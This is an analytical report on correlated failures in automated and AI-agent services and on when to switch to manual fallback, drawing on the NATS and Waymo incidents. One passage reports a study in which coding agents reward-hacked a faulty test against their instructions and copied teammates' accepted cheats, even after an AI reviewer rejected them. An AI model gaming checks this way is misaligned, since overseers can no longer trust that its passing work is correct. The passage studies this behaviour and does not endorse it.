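In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Among the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

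Most of the shared errors came from two of the specification's 15 conditions, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one often contains them. Knight and Leveson's team had also traced most of the joint failures in their experiment to a few faults, mainly in geometry.

Diversity still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed the faults peculiar to one program but not the common ones, so the worst group's failures equalled the number of joint failures within each language. The study covers one specification, so the size of the benefit for others is uncertain.

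### Language models that make the same mistakes

Evidence suggests that running a service's AI agents on models from several companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Switching to more accurate models may therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the proportion that are shared.

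Later measurements mostly agree that different AI models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15.

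Some of this agreement may arise because a question has a tempting wrong option that almost any model would choose. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by comparing each pair's agreement with how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question.

Different models' errors are sometimes only weakly correlated. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90 with one another. In the forecasting study, Claude and Gemini had correlated at 0.74. The two studies used different model versions and tasks, so an operator can't assume that a correlation measured on one kind of work holds for another.

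Correlations between pairs also have the weakness described above. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that with three or more models, pairwise figures can't determine how often all of them fail together. When Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, while a calculation from every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could lie between 3.0% and 8.1%. Chen's explanation, which has the same form as the beta-factor model, is that all the language models fail on certain problems and err independently on the rest.

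When 79 science questions came with answer options, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the options, there were ten questions that no model got right. A multiple-choice benchmark can therefore miss shared failures that would appear in open-ended work, where models can't guess from a list.

On the harder questions, a majority vote among three models of unequal quality was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best of the three. Among models of similar accuracy, three different ones were 2.7 points more accurate than three attempts by the single best model. Using different models for the AI units therefore helps modestly if the operator chooses ones that are about equally good and fail on different tasks.

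### Failures that spread from unit to unit

Many units can fail at once when a common cause affects them all directly. A failure can also start in one unit and spread to the others. For example, when a unit fails and its work moves to the remaining units, they can become overloaded. AI agents that read one another's work can also spread a fault by copying it.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. They could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Their instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Agents in teams could open a record of their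 teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. To isolate the cause, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the model used for most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% and 17% to 58% in two others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

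The high starting cheating rate of 44% probably has a common cause, a sentence added to the agents' instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among lone agents that read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. A line in shared instructions can therefore start the same failure in many agents before any of them has copied another.

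To test how far one cheat would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each, along with 64 agents that submitted honest code. The others could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. The share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned in the later rounds, so this is weaker evidence of copying than the experiments with a controlled record. The spread also depended on the task, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

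Rejecting cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, holding cheating in the networks to 12%. Isolating a faulty agent may therefore not be enough if other agents can still read its work. Vaid did not test whether deleting that work would stop the spread.

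### What remains of a threshold based on counting

If units fail independently, an operator can make handovers as rare as desired by lowering the threshold k. In the example, lowering k from 7 to 4 cuts the time spent below the threshold from 1.3% to 0.0009%. With shared failures at β = 0.1, the same change cuts it only from 1.9% to 1.0%, and lowering k further doesn't help, because a shared failure takes the system below every threshold at once. At k = 4, handovers happen about nine times a year, when they would happen once in 19 years if failures were independent.

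A failure that hits every unit at once also comes without warning. The number of working units drops straight from ten to zero, so staff have no time to prepare and no remaining units to share the work with. Even if staff started immediately, a ten-hour outage would leave 4,000 tasks undone. Standby units don't help if they run the same program on the same input, which is how Britain's flight-planning system lost both its main and backup computers in 2023.

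Shared silent failures are worse for a counting rule, since they may not change the count. If ten agents use one model and it misreads a new type of task, all ten appear to be working and may agree on the wrong answer, so having ten agents gives no extra protection against that fault. An operator can list what the units have in common, such as a model, a set of instructions, a data source or a power supply, and check, for each one, how many units would still work if it failed.

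The timing and causes of failures matter as well as their number. If three of ten units wear out over a month, the other seven are probably sound. But if three fail within minutes of the same update, every unit that received it is in doubt, and the operator may have reason to switch to manual operation even though seven still appear to work. The later section on AI systems covers how strongly a few failures point to a shared flaw.

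## What the manual fallback can carry

A failure that stops every unit at once leaves all the work to the staff. In the example so far, they can handle 300 tasks an hour, start immediately and make no mistakes. A real operator has to measure staff capacity, because headcount is a poor guide to how much people can do when the automation stops.

### From a headcount to a measured capacity

To estimate manual capacity, the operator measures how many tasks one person completes in an hour by hand, using only the tools that still work when the automation is off, and multiplies this by the number of trained people who can start now. That number is much smaller than the number employed. For example, a service whose staff work 40 hours a week needs at least 126 people to keep 30 on duty around the clock, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

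Suppose a manager estimates manual capacity at 300 tasks an hour by multiplying 30 trained people by ten tasks each. The actual capacity is lower because of limited workstations, errors and start-up time. The table shows the effect of correcting for each in turn over an eight-hour outage.

| Correction | Tasks an hour |
|---|---|
| None: 30 people, six minutes a task | 300 |
| There are only 24 workstations | 240 |
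| Staff get 5% of tasks wrong, and each error takes 12 minutes to put right | 218 |
| Staff need the first hour to get started | 191 on average |

At 191 tasks an hour, the staff outperform the automation only once nine of the ten units have stopped, instead of eight.

A slow start matters most in short outages. In a 90-minute outage, the same team completes 109 tasks while customers submit 1,050. In long outages, endurance matters most. If all 30 people work the same shift, capacity falls to zero when they go home, and covering the full day in twelve-hour shifts requires a second team of 30. People also slow down and make more mistakes as they tire, so a one-hour test can't show how much work they will complete in their tenth hour.

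From here on, the example's 300 is what the staff have shown they can complete after all such corrections.

### Britain's flight-planning failure of August 28, 2023

The manual fallback at NATS, which runs most of Britain's air traffic control, had less than a tenth of the automated system's capacity. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel appointed by the Civil Aviation Authority, Britain's aviation regulator, describes what happened when NATS had to rely on the fallback.

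Controllers need a flight plan for each aircraft that enters their airspace. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, sends these plans to NATS. A program at the Swanwick control centre extracts the British part of each route and passes it to the controllers' system. The program processes about 800 plans an hour in busy periods.

At 8:32 a.m. on a public holiday, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace, then searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them to the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, whose code, DVL, was in the original plan but stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program therefore calculated a route that left British airspace long before entering it. It treated this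 as a critical error and disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from reaching the controllers.

The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same thing. It had its own room, power supply and data feed, but it ran identical software. Both installations had stopped within about 20 seconds.

Staff now had to type in the flight plans. Swanwick had seven terminals for this, which staff normally used to correct the few plans that the program rejected. NATS's other centre, at Prestwick in Scotland, also had terminals, but nobody there was trained to enter a full plan. Capacity fell to about 60 plans an hour, or one every seven minutes at each terminal. According to NATS's own investigation, the operation was fully staffed by NATS's standards that day, so absences did not cause the drop.

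Traffic continued normally at first, because the controllers' system already held data for the next four hours. Controllers rely on this data to direct aircraft safely, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, height or route, so staff concentrated on updating flights that were already in the air. Even if they had entered only new plans, at 60 an hour, they would have extended the four-hour store by about 20 minutes. NATS told the panel that a bigger store would not have helped much, because after about two hours there are more changes than people can enter in time.

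From 11:00 a.m., NATS and Eurocontrol limited flights to 360 an hour across British airspace. They cut this to 60 at 12:30 p.m., just as the stored data ran out, and to 30 at 1:00 p.m. They chose each limit to match what the staff could keep up to date. The last limit was half the nominal manual rate of 60 plans an hour, partly because the limits covered only departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, and the staff also had to handle long-haul flights and aircraft already on their way.

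Restarting the program did not help because the system that fed it kept each plan in the queue until the program had processed it, and so sent the faulty plan again after every restart. An on-call engineer tried to fix the fault remotely from home, then came in, arriving at 11:47 a.m. NATS did not bring in the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure. The supplier estimated that its engineers found a solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m., and the last flight limits ended at 6:03 p.m.

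The staff kept the operation safe, and the failure caused no safety incidents. About 75% of planned flights operated, according to NATS, but the passengers from the rest formed a backlog that lasted all week. The regulator estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel puts the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

### Whether a larger fallback would have been worth it

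The panel asked NATS what a stronger manual operation would need. NATS estimated that about 200 more staff, on a round-the-clock roster for the busiest seven months, could provide 80% of the program's capacity for £10.75 million a year. It argued that typing on this scale would also produce more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk.

The panel accepted both arguments and concluded that neither safety nor cost justified a manual operation large enough to replace most of the program's work. It saw merit in smaller improvements, and recommended that NATS review its arrangements to keep as much airspace as possible available without flight limits for as long as possible.

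On cost alone, the decision is closer than this suggests. The extra staff would pay for themselves if they prevented one failure of this size every seven to nine years, and the program had run for almost five years before this failure. But one failure is not enough to estimate a rate, and some of the disruption would have happened even with 80% of normal capacity. The decision therefore depends heavily on the argument about errors, which rests on NATS's own judgement.

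Repairing the program sooner would have been cheaper. The program was working again one hour and 48 minutes after the first call that included the supplier. If NATS had made that call an hour into the failure, the program might have been back by about 11:20 a.m., more than an hour before the stored data ran out. That estimate is somewhat optimistic, because NATS's engineers had already made checks that helped the supplier by the time of the actual call. NATS also estimated that keeping specialist engineers on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel thought this might not be justified all year, but saw a case for it in the busy summer months.

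The panel concluded that the program should have set the faulty plan aside and carried on, which would have left staff with one plan to deal with instead of 800 an hour. Tests in June 2024 showed that the 2018 version of the program would have done this. The supplier rewrote the program in 2021 and left out the check responsible, which NATS had not known about.

The regulator had never audited changes to the program, because it chose what to audit mainly by the risk to safety. A fallback that is safe but can handle very little traffic is unlikely to be chosen that way. The panel recommended that the regulator also consider how much airspace capacity remains when a system runs on its fallback.

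### Why an average ratio says little about a surge

NATS's manual fallback always had little capacity. A fallback that copes on ordinary days can also fail when many machines need help at once. Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when its taxis sent requests to confirm that junctions with dark traffic lights were safe to cross faster than remote staff could handle them.

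Waymo said afterwards that it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts. It began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which reduces the number of confirmation requests. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures, coordinate further with the city and update its training for emergency crews. None of the measures it listed added staff to answer the requests.

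Two months later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The agents answer a car's request with advice, which the car can reject. They do not drive the cars or monitor them continuously.

Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how the requests are spread over time. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 30 cars then need help at once, with a standard deviation of about five, so an agent would almost always be free. But if a power cut makes 1,000 cars ask for help at once, and each answer takes a minute, the last car waits about 14 minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction. The ratio of agents to cars is the same in both cases because it reflects only the average load. The numbers of agents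 and cars are Waymo's, and the other inputs are assumptions.

To plan for a surge, an operator needs to know how many machines could need help at once, how long each request takes to answer, and how long a machine can safely wait. Driverless-car companies don't disclose even the ordinary rate of requests. In February 2026 a US senator asked seven of them, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

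The order in which staff answer requests may also matter. In San Francisco, some of the stalled cars blocked others. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that clearing such a jam could require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Smith also speculates that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

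Remote staff also make mistakes. The senator's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. An operator who measures only how quickly staff answer would miss this kind of failure.

### When people alone cannot keep up

Once a surge is over, staff can work through the queue it left. If demand stays above their capacity, the queue keeps growing. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give the condition in terms of human time. Let D be the number of tasks that arrive per hour, t the average number of hours of human work that a task takes by hand, and H the hours of work that the team can supply in each hour. The queue has no stable average, and waits grow without limit, if

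D × t ≥ H

In the example, 700 tasks arrive per hour and each takes six minutes. That makes 70 hours of work every hour, so the service would need more than 70 people to run by hand at normal demand. With a team of 30, it has to keep some automation running, turn customers away or let the backlog grow by 400 tasks an hour.

If some of the automation still works, the same reasoning gives the share of tasks that it must handle. Let s be the human time that an automated task still needs, for checking the result and correcting any errors that slip through. The queue is stable only if the automated share is greater than

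(D × t − H) / (D × (t − s))

If automated tasks need no staff time, this comes to 57%, or 400 tasks an hour, which four units can just provide. If staff instead spend a minute checking each automated result, and 5% of the results contain an error that they miss and later spend 12 minutes correcting, then s is 1.6 minutes. The automated share then has to exceed 78%, or about 545 tasks an hour, which takes six units. If s is 2.6 minutes or more, 30 people can't keep up even when the automation handles every task.

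The threshold for switching depends partly on whether staff must check the output of the units still running. An operator who plans to run four units alongside 300 tasks an hour of manual work assumes that nobody has to check those units' output. But after several other units have failed for unknown reasons, the operator may want it checked.

Bartolucci and Vivo also argue that even rational reviewers check less thoroughly under load. Time spent on one result delays everything behind it, so as the queue grows it makes sense to check only the results that look most likely to be wrong. In one of their calculations, when the outputs became riskier on average, the chance of error needed to justify a check rose from 11% to 33%. These figures come from a model with assumed values, and the paper does not test them on real reviewers. But if the mechanism holds, an error rate measured on a quiet day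 will underestimate the rate on a day when the automation has failed.

### Whether people keep the skill

Even a careful measurement of manual capacity can go out of date if staff stop doing the work by hand. Much of the recent debate concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI program to mark suspicious areas on the screen. The doctors used the program for some examinations, and the study compared only the examinations done without it.

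The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the program arrived. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% of 648 examinations, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was a before-and-after comparison without random assignment, so something else may have changed. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, notes that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 once the program was in use, and that tired or hurried doctors might find less. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*, the detection rate with the program switched on was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although the program is supposed to raise detection. This makes another cause more plausible,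 because a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could lower both rates, while lost skill could do so only if the program failed to make up for it.

Other critics accept the result but interpret it differently. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in the journal letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, describe it as a reallocation of skill, in which doctors who can rely on a program to spot growths may give more attention to other parts of the examination. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the program is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that better trials should establish whether the effect is real.

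A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had an AI program, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the program and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

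The trial can't rule out a loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. The less experienced group had also gained about a year and a half of practice since the first phase, which could hide some loss of skill.

The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss may occur while doctors are using AI and fade after they stop. The Polish situation is closer to a manual fallback, in which people take over immediately after a long period of routine automation. But the Polish doctors still examined every patient themselves. Staff whose service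 normally runs without them may get no practice at all, and neither study shows how much they would lose.

If the Polish effect is real, an operator who recorded only tasks per hour would have missed it. After the program arrived, the centres found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations but carried out far more of them, which would have looked like an improvement.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The survey does not show whether this concern is justified.

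### Drills and the 72-hour test

A drill, in which staff do the work by hand for a set time, can measure most of the quantities above without interrupting the service. With all ten units working, the operator in the example can send 300 of the 700 hourly tasks to staff and leave 400 to the automation. Staff get practice, and the operator learns how fast and how accurately they work. One hour is too short to measure the error rate precisely, though. If staff get 15 of 300 tasks wrong, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%.

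A more demanding proposal, developed mainly for chemical plants, would require an organisation to show that it can run for 72 hours without AI while keeping errors within an agreed limit. The proposal also sets a target for the *time to safe manual control*, which is how long staff need to bring the process into a stable state within its safety limits once the AI is off. The suggested target for one unit of a plant is 30 minutes. The plant would also record how many of its staff had taken part in a drill without AI.

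A 72-hour test is long enough to check shift changes, fatigue and the supply of trained people, which a one-hour drill cannot. But it is of little use unless the operator specifies how much work the staff must complete. At normal demand, the example service would end the 72 hours with 28,800 tasks undone, and ten working units would need another 96 hours to clear them. The service could pass only if the operator had agreed beforehand that 300 tasks an hour was acceptable and had decided what to do about the remaining tasks.

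The evidence for the 72-hour and 30-minute figures is weak, because both are proposals. The exercise that accompanies them illustrates what a drill might reveal, but it is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of what happens in real plants. In it, the staff of a distillation column expect to stabilise the column by hand within 15 to 30 minutes, then find that it could take much longer.

The case for drills in general is stronger, though it rests largely on hindsight. During the 2023 failure, NATS briefed airlines and airports through a telephone conference system that could not handle everyone who needed it. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel thought realistic testing should have exposed this beforehand. A report on the December 2014 NATS outage had already described a significant lack of joint planning for major incidents. The panel recommended that the whole industry rehearse such failures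 regularly, as other sectors do, because systems and people change.

To preserve individual skill, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, propose similar sessions for trainees. Neither letter cites a trial showing that such practice preserves skill, or how much would be enough. Separate records are still useful, because without them an operator can't tell whether the staff's unaided performance is changing.

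A planned drill usually underestimates how long manual operation takes to start, because everyone knows when the drill begins and the right people are there. When NATS's system failed on a public holiday, the specialist engineer was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site. To find out how many people are available at short notice, the operator has to hold some drills unannounced, including at night and on holidays.

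## Choosing between a strict and a lenient threshold

Once an operator has measured what staff can complete by hand, capacity alone gives a first threshold. Let c be the number of tasks that one working unit completes per hour, and m the number that the whole staff can complete. If failed units simply stop, and only the number of completed tasks matters, the operator should keep the automation on while its working units together complete at least m tasks an hour. The threshold is then

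k = m / c

rounded up to a whole number. In the example, k = 300 / 100 = 3. This is a very lenient threshold, since the automation keeps running through seven failures out of ten.

### What a strict threshold costs

To compare thresholds, the operator can work out the average capacity under each one. If P(j) is the binomial probability that exactly j of the n units work, the average under a threshold k is

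A(k) = c × [k × P(k) + (k + 1) × P(k + 1) + … + n × P(n)] + m × P(fewer than k units work)

The first part covers the time when the automation is on, and the second covers the time when staff have taken over. Engineers call such an average *performability*. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017) calculates it for programmable chips in spacecraft by multiplying the probability of each state by the output in that state, counting failed states as zero. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) uses a similar sum for processors that keep running until more than a set number of their parts have failed. With a manual fallback, the output below the threshold is m instead of zero.

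| Threshold k | Average capacity, q = 0.1 | Time on manual | Average capacity, q = 0.3 | Time on manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 544 | 65% | 320 | 97% |
| 9 | 777 | 26% | 392 | 85% |
| 8 | 873 | 7% | 509 | 62% |
| 3 | 900 | almost none | 700 | 0.2% |

An operator who switches to manual operation whenever any of the ten units fails averages 544 tasks an hour from a service that could average 900, because all ten units work only 35% of the time. If each unit is down 30% of the time, all ten work only 3% of the time, and the average is barely above what staff would manage without automation.

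Lowering the threshold from k + 1 to k adds P(k) × (kc − m) to the average. Going from ten to nine adds 0.387 × (900 − 300), or 232 tasks an hour. The gain is positive whenever kc exceeds m, whatever the value of q. The failure rate therefore affects how much output is lost by setting the threshold too strictly, but not which threshold is best.

The table somewhat exaggerates the loss in output, because customers submit only 700 tasks an hour and the service can't use capacity beyond that. When q is 0.1, the service completes an average of 672 tasks an hour with k = 8 and 699 with k = 3. When q is 0.3, the averages are 453 and 644.

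### When failed units produce wrong results

Silent failures change the answer. With j units working and the other n − j failing silently at full speed, the automation gets jc tasks right and (n − j)c wrong each hour. Suppose each wrong result undoes the value of h correct ones. The automation is then worth jc − h(n − j)c, and the operator should keep it on while this is at least m. Solving for j gives the break-even threshold:

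k = (m/c + nh) / (1 + h)

again rounded up. If h is 0, a wrong result is no worse than a missing one, and the formula reduces to m/c. For h = 1, 3 and 9, it gives 6.5, 8.25 and 9.3, so the thresholds are 7, 9 and 10.

The next table shows the average net output, in correct tasks per hour, for q = 0.1, assuming that every failure is silent and the operator knows how many units have failed but not which ones.

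| Threshold k | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 544 | 544 | 544 | 544 |
| 9 | 777 | 738 | 660 | 428 |
| 8 | 873 | 796 | 641 | 176 |
| 7 | 896 | 802 | 612 | 44 |
| 3 | 900 | 800 | 600 | 0 |

When h is 1, the exact threshold hardly matters, since any threshold from 3 to 8 comes within 1% of the best. But when h is 9, lowering the threshold from 10 to 8 loses about two-thirds of the value.

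Few operators can estimate h exactly, but a rough estimate is usually enough. In the example, the threshold is 8 for any h between 1.3 and 2.5, 9 for h between 2.5 and 6, and 10 for h above 6. Some cases are clear-cut, such as that of Knight Capital, which lost more than $2 million for each of the 212 customer orders that set off its faulty program. No small retail order could have earned the firm anything close to that.

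The formula assumes that every unit is fully loaded. At a demand of 700, each unit gets only 70 tasks an hour, so 70 replaces c. The thresholds become 5, 8, 9 and 10. One silent failure then justifies switching if h is above 4.7, two if it is above 1.9, and three if it is above 0.9.

### Isolating the failed units instead

If the operator can isolate every silently failing unit, the threshold returns to m/c, or 3 in the example, however large h is.

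The operator needs to know which units have failed, not only how many. Suppose six of the ten units are failing silently and the operator removes six at random. On average, 1.6 of the remaining four are sound. The sound units complete 160 tasks an hour correctly, and the faulty ones get 240 wrong. The proportion of wrong results is unchanged, and the service now leaves 300 tasks undone.

An operator may find only some of the failed units. If the operator isolates a share d of them, the break-even formula still holds with h(1 − d) in place of h. With h = 9, isolating 90% of the failed units lowers the threshold from 10 to 7, and even isolating 99% lowers it only to 4.

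Detectors for silent faults can fall well short of that. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested one on two small language models by corrupting their calculations during training. The detector caught 71% of the faults in one model and 63% in the other. It caught over 78% of the largest faults but only 41% to 43% of the smallest, and raised one false alarm in 1,628 training steps. If an operator found failed units at those overall rates, the threshold for h = 9 would fall only from 10 to 9. This comparison somewhat understates the detector's usefulness, since a faulty unit that keeps making errors can be caught on any of them.

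The operator can also gather more information. *Near-Optimal Design for Fault-Tolerant Systems with Homogeneous Components under Incomplete Information* (Arabneydi and Aghdam, 2020) is about a system of identical parts in which the number of faulty ones is unknown. At each step, the operator can do nothing, inspect the system at a cost to learn how many parts are faulty, or repair it. In the example with six silent failures, isolating the six yields 100 more tasks per hour than switching to staff, so identifying them gains 100 tasks for every hour that the failures would otherwise last. The gain is greater if h is large and the operator would have left the automation on.

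Nolan (2022) argues in *Why Health Checks are Like Sidewalks* that automatic health checks work well for an occasional failure but can make matters worse when many units fail at once, because isolating those units can overload the remaining ones.

Some software therefore stops isolating failed components when too few working ones remain. *Panic threshold* describes such a rule in Envoy, a widely used program that distributes requests among servers. Envoy normally sends requests only to servers that pass their checks. If fewer than half pass, it ignores the checks and sends requests either to all the servers or to none, depending on the operator's settings.

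Suppose, as before, that each unit crashes if it receives more than 110 tasks an hour. With four units left, isolation sends each of them 175, and they crash as well. Spreading the 700 tasks over all ten units, including the six stopped ones, loses 420 tasks but keeps the other 280. Envoy's default threshold of 50% would trigger this too late, because the last six working units would already be receiving 117 tasks each. The operator would need to set the threshold at 70%.

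AWS's *Health checks for your target groups* describes a more lenient rule, under which a load balancer sends work to every server if all of them fail their checks. This makes sense if the check itself is at fault. Nolan warns that a faulty change to a health check can cause an outage even when the service still works. But the rule is a poor one if the servers really are returning wrong results.

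### Demand, mistakes by staff and work left undone

A strict threshold loses less work when demand is low. If customers submit only 250 tasks an hour at night, staff can complete them all, so switching to manual operation loses nothing. A single silent failure then justifies the switch, even if h is 0, because it spoils 25 tasks an hour that staff would have done correctly. An operator could sensibly use a stricter threshold at night than at midday, provided the night shift can also complete 300 tasks an hour.

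Mistakes by staff make the best threshold more lenient. The example's figure of 300 allows for errors that somebody finds and corrects, but others may go unnoticed. Suppose staff finish m tasks an hour, a share e contain errors that nobody catches, and each of these errors does enough harm to cancel the benefit of h correct tasks. An hour of manual work is then worth m × (1 − e(1 + h)) correct tasks. With e = 5% and h = 9, the 300 tasks are worth 150 correct ones. If the operator has isolated the failed units, the automation is better than manual work with as few as two working units.

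Hospitals provide some evidence of such mistakes. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in *A review of prescribing & administration errors*, studied an unplanned failure of the computer system in a London intensive care service, where staff had moved all prescriptions to paper. They compared the paper charts of 47 patients with the electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy. Pharmacists had double-checked the charts during the failure, but not consistently. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* explains that copying by hand makes such errors more likely, and that they can be hard to notice because the electronic checks that would have caught them are off.

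Errors in paper-based work do not always lead to harm. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, interviewed 16 staff of an English hospital that had been without its electronic pathology system for three weeks. The hospital recorded no harm to patients, though staff disagreed strongly about how close it had come to a serious incident. Staff had mostly improvised, even though formal guidance existed.

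Undone work may do harm too. If each undone task cancels the value of u correct ones, the break-even formula holds with h replaced by

(h − u) / (1 + u)

With h = 9 and u = 1, this comes to 4, and the threshold falls from 10 to 9. If leaving a task undone is as bad as getting it wrong, the threshold returns to 3. Unfinished work was dangerous when Waymo's taxis stalled. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) quotes a text message in which San Francisco's mayor told Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire truck from reaching an active fire.

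If a wrong result does irreversible harm, h can be so large that suspecting a failure is enough reason to switch. Suppose all ten units seem to work, but there is a probability p that one is failing silently. At a demand of 700, switching gives up 400 tasks an hour, while staying on the automation loses 70 × (1 + h) × p on average. Switching is better if p(1 + h) exceeds 5.7. This means p must exceed about 6% if h = 100, but only about 0.6% if h = 1,000. The case for switching is stronger if staff can catch up on the 400 tasks later.

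### When the next failure comes before staff are ready

If staff need time to start, the operator has to call them before the automation reaches the break-even point. Suppose they need eight hours because the next shift has to come in, each unit runs for 90 hours on average before it fails, and nobody repairs failed units in the meantime. If the operator calls them when three units are left, there is a 23% chance that fewer than three will be working by the time staff are ready. Calling them when four are left reduces this to 4%. If staff need only one hour, the chance is 3% when the operator calls at three units and less than 0.1% at four.

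A slow fallback therefore justifies a margin of a unit or more, while a fast one needs little. That changes if failures share a cause. If that cause leaves each remaining unit only ten more hours on average, the chance of losing one of the last three within an hour rises from 3% to 26%. The operator can call staff early without handing over early, so this precaution doesn't have to reduce output.

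A fixed threshold also ignores how much longer the service has to run. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025) studies whether to abort a mission that has value only if it succeeds when the system seems defective. Aborting takes time, and the system can still fail during it. The paper proves that no single fixed limit on the system's estimated condition is best when the chance of deterioration depends on how long the system has been in its present state. It also discusses a simpler rule, which is to abort after a warning only if the time left in the mission exceeds a certain limit. In the example, calling in staff who need an hour to start achieves nothing if the service closes in an hour, even if only two units are working.

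### The case for a strict threshold

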